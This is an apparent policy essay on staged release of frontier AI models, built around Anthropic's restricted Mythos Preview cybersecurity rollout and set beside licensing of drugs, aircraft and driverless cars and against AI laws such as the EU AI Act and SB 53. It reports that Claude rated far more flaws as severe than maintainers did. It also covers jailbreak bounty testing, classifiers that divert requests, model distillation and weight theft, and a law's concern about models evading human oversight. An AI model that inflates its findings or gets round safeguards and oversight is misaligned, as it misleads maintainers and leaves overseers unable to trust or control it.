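The next major test of staged release was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to have such abilities before long. It decided not to sell the model to the public and to give it first to organisations that could use it to repair their own software.

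| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive security work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | The same, if they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The general public | Claude Fable 5, with classifiers |
| 9 June | Existing Glasswing partners | Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards |
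| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting | Three tiers of access, with fewer safeguards at each |

Critics suspected another publicity stunt. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, separated two abilities that the announcement had mentioned together: *vulnerability discovery*, which means finding a weakness in software, and *exploit development*, which means working out how to use that weakness to break in.

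Epoch AI measured the second by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and comparing Mythos Preview with the trend among earlier models since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equal from results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a marked improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

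The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Publicly recorded serious flaws in 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity.

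Mythos Preview was a large advance in building working exploits, which attackers need, so Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from them. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and they could have done much of that with models already on sale. The partners still benefited from Mythos Preview because it could show that a suspected flaw was real by building an exploit, which reduced false alarms and helped engineers decide what to repair first.

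Fable 5 then made most of the model's abilities available to everyone but withheld the dangerous ones. Its classifiers divert requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts to copy the model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that some of the requests they caught were harmless. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for a bounty found no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that reliably defeats all the safeguards. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

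The timing of that release is harder to assess. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop" strong enough safeguards. A week later it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough for general release. It had been working on them for months and may have finished. But neither announcement gave a test score that the safeguards had to reach. Any agreed signal for release was therefore of limited use, because outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard.

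Later in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw and restore the models because every copy in use was on servers that it or its cloud partners ran.

### Flaws fixed during the head start

The best measure of a head start for defenders is how many flaws they fix before attackers get similar tools. Early results from large companies were encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000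 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners.

That larger number is the count of flaws found, and a company may take months to repair them. Outsiders also cannot check the number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find and patch a flaw in its own product without any public record.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is a better test because Anthropic publishes running totals. The company itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later update of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

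| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Problems arrived faster than people could deal with them, as with unemployment in a fast rollout. At 23 a week, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years.

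The real backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are wrong. More than 3,000 of the reports had gone to maintainers without being checked by an outside firm. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an audit by the security company VulnCheck, found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

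Far more vulnerabilities have been found than fixed, as both VulnCheck and Anthropic acknowledge, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. But VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is misleading, because the 37,966 are candidates, most of which no human had yet checked or passed on. The 217 come from a public list of individual findings that is less complete than the dashboard's total of 629. KIberblick also concludes that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is justified.

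VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number might equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the aim of the project. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have done with the same model in April.

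A shortage of people seems to limit repair, and a longer head start would not fix that by itself. In May Anthropic said that businesses had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. They were fast because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic initially donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. Shifting some of that money towards repair might have made the same head start considerably more useful. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes a later Anthropic fund to which open-source projects can apply for help with fixing flaws.

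### How much time staging buys

Defenders' head start ends when attackers first get a comparable model by any route. Attackers might break the safeguards on the public version, use a rival's model with weaker safeguards, download open weights or steal the original. A developer controls only some of these routes, so its release date is a poor guide to how long the head start will last.

Restricted capabilities spread most predictably when rivals build comparable models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate is similar. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, an ordinary leading model would match it in exploit development around November 2026, with a confidence interval of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was only about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

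Open-weight models would arrive a little later. In late 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. By October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Adding three months to the November date would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview around February 2027, about ten months after the first restricted release. This estimate is rough because the three-month figure is over a year old and measures general ability instead of hacking ability. Open models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in real work, so defenders may have somewhat more time.

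In March 2024, Scharre estimated that developers cut off from the newest chips would match a leading model two to three years later, a longer gap than forecasters now expect. He also calculated that the cost of training a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or to roughly a quarter each year. At that rate, even if nobody publishes or steals anything, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years, which many more organisations could afford.

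Imitation can shorten the time other developers need to catch up. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude in this way, and Fable 5's classifiers pass suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Imitators need many answers, so they gain more from a public service than from a model that only fifty organisations can use. Even a general release with good safeguards may therefore help someone offer a similar model without safeguards sooner.

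The head start could end suddenly if someone stole the model's weights. The LLaMA leak was possible because Meta had given researchers copies of the weights. Glasswing partners send requests to a hosted service, so a dishonest partner could misuse the model but could not take the weights. Someone might still steal them by breaking into the servers where they are stored.

A head start of six to ten months is enough to repair an individual flaw. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious one. By convention, whoever found the flaw publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users can install the patch first. But this timetable depends on maintainers not being overwhelmed and users installing updates promptly. Hospitals and water companies often run old software for years. The head start helps them mainly if they use it to take general precautions,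 such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, which protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Holding back or releasing early

OpenAI drew a different lesson from GPT-2. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), it said it had once imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, arriving in a single leap. Developers would get no practice with similar systems, so they had to rehearse by treating weaker models such as GPT-2 with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually better systems and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Its policy, *iterative deployment*, is to release models early and often, so that each is only a modest step beyond the last.

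Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended staged release in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand what is happening and adjust. If a company keeps its models secret for years, people have nothing to adjust to until a very capable system arrives all at once.

Holding a model back and releasing it early are both meant to give society time, but people use that time differently. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview while selected defenders prepared for a danger the company had already identified. Under iterative deployment, everybody gets used to AI in general, and developers discover dangers they had not thought of. A release limited to two hundred organisations checking their own software would reveal little about how a model affects lonely teenagers or an election campaign.

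Iterative deployment depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last. If a new model is slightly better at hacking than its predecessor, misuse of the predecessor is a good guide to how the new one will be misused. Mythos Preview's advance in exploit development was equal to about seven months of ordinary progress. Earlier models could rarely build a working exploit, while Mythos Preview often could, so experience with them would have been a poor guide to its misuse. A developer can test for such jumps before release, so it need not use the same release policy for every model.

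Staged release also depends on each mistake doing little harm. Gans's model supports early and wide deployment when the developer can reverse it, and a hosted chatbot that gives bad advice roughly meets that condition. If a public model helped criminals break into thousands of companies in its first week, the developer could switch it off, but that would not undo the theft of data. Early release can also speed up rivals by showing them what is possible and giving them answers to imitate.

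The case for delaying a release is weak when nobody has anything definite to do with the time. Engineers can use six months to patch software, but it is much less clear what newspaper readers or governments should have done during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, apart from getting used to the idea that a machine might have written what they were reading. People get used to that mostly by seeing examples, which favours early release. The company also forgoes revenue during a delay, so commercial pressure to widen access grows.

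The release of Fable 5 combined the two policies, which seems better than applying either to a whole model. Anthropic released the model to the public for writing, programming and research, where gradual experience is useful, but withheld help with hacking, where a known group of people had repairs to make. This works only while the classifiers can tell these uses apart, and a programmer checking code for mistakes can look a lot like an attacker searching for a way in.

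### Who gets access first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as "differential access", with the model going at first to a few major technology companies. Some were already among the richest companies in the world, and Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Early access could give these companies an advantage over smaller competitors, because Mythos Preview was both a security tool and the best programming model Anthropic had tested.

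A good argument for the choice is that when Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where no organisation has access to the model. Giving the same access to a thousand small firms would protect fewer people and create more opportunities for misuse. The argument is weaker for software that organisations write for themselves. A regional bank in Kenya benefits from a safer version of Windows but still has to find the flaws in its own payment system, and attackers may soon have better tools than it does.

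The expansion in June partly addressed this concern by bringing in power, water and healthcare organisations from more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders could not judge the selection. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen countries, citing the Financial Times, which got the list from a person familiar with the matter. All are friendly to the United States, and all except India are rich. Anthropic has said it wants to extend the programme to many more places, but a company subject to American law and in regular discussion with the American government is unlikely to choose purely by need.

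Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme through which security professionals have been able to apply for access since October. This is fairer than waiting for an invitation, though large organisations can still get more access. Individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Business customers of Anthropic's programming interface or its Enterprise plan can apply for the next tier, Red Team Access, which also covers *penetration testing*, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The Hacker News reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 was given 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards blocked 46 at the lowest tier and none at the next, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

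These were complete attacks, so it makes sense to block them for users who are permitted only to defend. But a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone treats it as urgent, and the lowest tier could make that harder. In 2024, Scharre raised the related concern that limited release reduces the number and variety of researchers who can study the best models. Some of the researchers left out might otherwise find faults in the developer's own safety claims.

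Releasing the weights would remove the inequality, but it would also give attackers immediate access to the whole model. A developer can reduce the inequality more safely by paying for poorer organisations' use of the model, vetting applicants through trusted bodies in their own countries, and publishing its criteria. Some inequality would remain, because organisations with few engineers cannot make much use of a tool that produces repairs faster than they can check them. Money and staff may help these organisations more than early access.

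## What licensing has done for medicines, aircraft and driverless cars

Anthropic decided for itself when Claude Fable 5 was safe enough to release, whereas a company that needs a licence must first convince an authority. Legislators therefore have to define where research ends and use begins, and they have done so in some detail for medicines, aircraft and driverless cars. In all three, companies may do almost anything in a laboratory or on a private test track. They need permission for experiments that could hurt people, and they must provide much more evidence before they can sell the product.

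### Drug trials and approval

An American company that wants to test a new compound on people must first send the FDA its animal data, including any signs of toxicity. It then tests the drug on progressively larger groups. The agency gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Usual length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose is safe? | 70% |
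| II | Up to several hundred patients | Months to two years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Does it work, and is it safe enough? | 25–30% |
| IV, after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | What rare or slow harms did the trials miss? | |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 6% of the drugs entering phase I get through phase III. The phase III figure looks too low. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, found that between 2011 and 2020 about 58% of drugs in phase III went on to an application for approval, and that the FDA approved 91% of applications. But BIO found more failures in phase I, so its estimate of the overall success rate was similar, at about 8%. Some of these failures have little to do with safety. TrialSearch's *What Are the Phases of Clinical Trials?* lists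 toxicity as a common reason for stopping after phase II, along with weak effects and poor sales prospects where similar drugs exist.

Phase III trials are large enough to show whether most drugs work, but too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would harm 1,000 of every million people who took it. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had taken it by then.

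### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Before 1962, an American company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better data. In the countries that allowed it, about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations because their mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

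Kelsey's refusal did not protect everyone in the United States. The company that wanted to sell thalidomide there had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigational" drug, and they passed it on to about 20,000 patients. The law barely regulated such experiments, so the company could distribute the drug widely and call it research. At least 17 American children were born with malformations.

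Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The amendments also closed the legal gap that had let thalidomide reach American patients, by giving the FDA authority over human trials and requiring doctors to obtain patients' consent.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 US drug law had done more harm than good. American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more by going without good new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

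The amendments probably caused only part of the fall in new drugs. Economists who later compared the United States with Britain found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, though the decline was considerably steeper in the United States.

Peltzman also measured a drug's benefit largely by what people were willing to buy. That is reasonable for a sleeping pill, because patients can tell whether they slept, but a doctor with a few dozen heart patients cannot tell whether a drug is preventing deaths. In the 1980s American doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to many heart attack survivors because both drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A controlled trial then found that patients taking them died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo. Doctors had chosen the drugs in good faith, so a measure based on sales would have wrongly shown them to be beneficial.

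### Faster approval and what it gives up

By the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached British patients years before American patients. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines for its reviews. The typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need serious new warnings. Hiring more reviewers seems to be a safer way to speed up approval than setting deadlines.

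The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 are the best-known case of fast approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper that returns to Peltzman's question with newer cases, concludes that accelerating them brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the wider economy. The companies still ran phase III trials, and the one by Pfizer and BioNTech had more than 40,000 participants. They saved time by running steps in parallel, and governments took on much of the financial risk by ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The paper also points out that delay can create its own risks, because people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control.

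*Accelerated approval*, which also dates from 1992, does lower the standard of evidence. For a serious disease, a company may rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that is likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Patients get the drug years earlier, but some will take a drug that does not work. The encainide trial showed that a drug can improve a convincing surrogate and still kill patients.

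Approval can also be slow to undo. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. By then, Congress had allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The change is sensible because a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales.

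Companies pay for most of the trials. Delays leave patients ill for longer and reduce companies' sales, since a patent usually keeps running during trials. Companies can also influence the outcome, because they design the trials and their fees now cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's budget for reviewing drugs. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen, before the decision. Strict rules can help established firms as much as lax ones, by keeping competitors out. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the FDA made it easier to approve generic copies after 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

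### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a prototype, and may not carry paying passengers in it. To sell the aircraft for airline use, the manufacturer needs a *type certificate* for the design. Its engineers show through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets each rule. Some rules are easy to test, such as the requirement that everyone be able to leave a full airliner within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

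Engineers can check compliance with other rules only by calculation. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should generally occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore estimate the chance of such a failure from the known failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will respond, and a wrong assumption can make a dangerous design look safe.

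This happened with the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Boeing had put larger engines on an existing design, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing also added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in some conditions, based on a single sensor. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but some key FAA officials did not learn of the change. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

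Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing also presented the MAX as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so many unchanged parts did not have to meet the newest rules.

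The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not easily hire enough staff to do the work. Commercial flying became extremely safe under this arrangement. But the employees depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported experiencing undue pressure. Delegation is especially risky when the regulator keeps too few experts to know which questions it should ask directly.

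A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. China grounded its MAX fleet the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries. US airlines could not fly the MAX again until late 2020.

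Boeing and the airlines paid for that delay, and passengers mostly flew on other aircraft, whereas a patient may have no alternative to a new drug. A regulator can be stricter when the existing product is good. Congress restricted delegation in 2020, and the FAA has since limited the pace of production as well as requiring certification. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's production of the model at 38 a month until quality improved. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

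### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses driverless cars in three steps. It updated the requirements in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Permit | Who can take over the driving | Road testing needed first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver at the wheel | None, but the company must test off public roads | No |
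| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles with a driver | No |
| Commercial deployment | Nobody at the wheel | 50,000 more miles without a driver | Yes, with a second regulator's approval |

Each 50,000 figure rises to 500,000 for heavy trucks, which California had previously excluded. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to have cover for $5 million in damages before it starts testing.

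California's legal definitions of testing and deployment for driverless cars are stricter than the ones that applied to thalidomide. A company may call a drive a test only if its own staff or contractors are operating the car to assess or demonstrate the system. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* treats any other driverless operation on public roads as deployment. Companies also may not charge fares during testing, so they cannot run a taxi business indefinitely and call it an experiment.

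Meeting the mileage requirements is weak evidence of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the cities where it operates. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A system with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of completing the distance without one. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case and the record after deployment.

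By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Injuries of any severity were 82% less common, and injuries to pedestrians 93% less common. Fatal crashes are still too rare for a confident comparison, since American drivers would be expected to have only three or four over that distance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

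If these figures are even roughly right, delay leads to more injuries. Companies need a second approval, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC approved the accompanying passenger safety plan nearly nine months later, on 14 August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo had dated that plan January 2026, so the commission was responsible for at most seven and a half months of the gap. Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone in October.

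### Suspending Cruise and restricting Waymo

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023 the CPUC let both companies charge for driverless rides at all hours, despite objections from city officials. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety, partly by failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise could still test with a driver at the wheel, but its driverless business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

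A regulator usually depends on the company for the details of an accident, so concealment is probably the easiest way for a firm to undermine a licence. California's older rules made this worse. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out that companies had to report every crash to the DMV while testing, but not when operating under a commercial permit. Companies therefore had to disclose less as more people came to depend on the cars. The 2026 rules extend crash reporting and require data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic.

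The new rules also allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026, a year after the company had started offering freeway rides to the public. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways until the company proves that they can handle such situations. The cars may still drive on city streets, and Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too.

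*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eleven entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. A regulator that waited for injury statistics would have had no basis to act. California's test is instead whether a severe injury is substantially likely if the cars keep driving while officials investigate.

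A software repair is quick to install, but it may not work. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had their warning lights flashing, and said it had already updated every affected vehicle. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the known violations had happened after it. The freeway ban is better designed, because it requires proof that the cars can cope before they return to freeways.

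Unions also have an interest in the rules. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August to overturn the new rules for driverless trucks. It argues that the DMV failed to study the dangers or consult the public properly. Its members' jobs are also at stake, though that does not make its safety argument wrong. A firm that dislikes the rules can leave the state. Pony.ai moved its operations out of California after the DMV suspended its permits twice, according to the California State Assembly.

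### Which of these conditions AI models meet

Licensing works best for a product that an authority can define. A drug is a particular molecule, and a type certificate covers a particular design. An AI model's weights are just as easy to identify, but its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and extra training that customers add. Its uses are also far more varied. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others. A model approved for writing software could be used for medical advice the same day. Developers could also follow Boeing's example and present a substantially new model as an update to an approved one. Driverless taxis and tools for reading X-rays may also rely on AI, but they are much easier to license because their use is fixed.

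The authority also needs something to measure. Regulators can count deaths in a drug trial or injuries per million miles driven. For AI, testers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as building a working exploit, but they have no agreed measure of harm to public debate or to students' learning. Aircraft engineers can estimate a risk too small to observe because they know how often each part fails. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, which has no comparable parts. This is a serious problem for proposals to certify models the way regulators certify aircraft.

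A slow product cycle gives a regulator time to finish its work. Airliners stay in production for decades, and a drug sold today will be the same drug in twenty years. But only two months separated the AI models Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. A phase III trial takes one to four years, so it would have been testing a model that competitors had already overtaken.

California's permit system for driverless cars probably fits AI best, because it covers products whose software keeps changing. The DMV licenses a company to operate under stated conditions, allows more as evidence accumulates, and can forbid one use while still permitting others. A regulator could do much the same with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not with one whose weights anyone can download. Failures would be harder to detect than they are with cars. Construction workers and passing drivers notice when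 a car enters a closed lane, but the only person who sees a chatbot's bad advice may be the one who follows it.

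## Government approval of AI models before release

California's driverless-car permits cover one product with one main use. Neither California nor the European Union requires a licence for general-purpose AI models. Both require the largest developers to assess and report risks, but let them decide when to release their models. The US federal government began approving some releases case by case in June 2026, although Congress had passed no law requiring this.

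China went further much earlier. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The rules exempt research and internal use. Hundreds of services have registered, so prior approval evidently doesn't prevent frequent releases. But much of the assessment checks whether a model avoids forbidden political content. Few democracies would want to copy that check, and it is easier to carry out than testing whether a model could help someone break into a bank.

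### The EU AI Act and "placing on the market"

The EU's AI Act does not apply to most research. Article 2 exempts models built solely for scientific research and, separately, research, testing and development on any model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company cannot try a system on the public and call it development, the way the US distributor of thalidomide did with the drug.

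*Placing on the market* means supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even if nobody pays. A developer that shares a model only with American partners has not placed it on the market. A company that uses a model only for its own internal work generally has not either, unless that work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

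Once a general-purpose model is on the market, the EU's AI Act requires its developer to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. That can happen before training ends, so this duty can apply during what the Act otherwise treats as development.

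The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to the finished system and follow a separate timetable.

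A developer does not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank, points out that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and evaluate a model under Article 92, with help from independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but this comes too late if the model's weights are already public.

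### California's SB 53 and internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, defined roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

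Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to anyone outside the company, except people who are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. A limited release such as Project Glasswing would therefore probably count as deployment. Under the EU's definition, it would count only once a partner in the EU received access.

SB 53 is also more explicit about internal deployment. The developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. These summaries are not public, and the law gives the state no power to stop internal use or a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the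 smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

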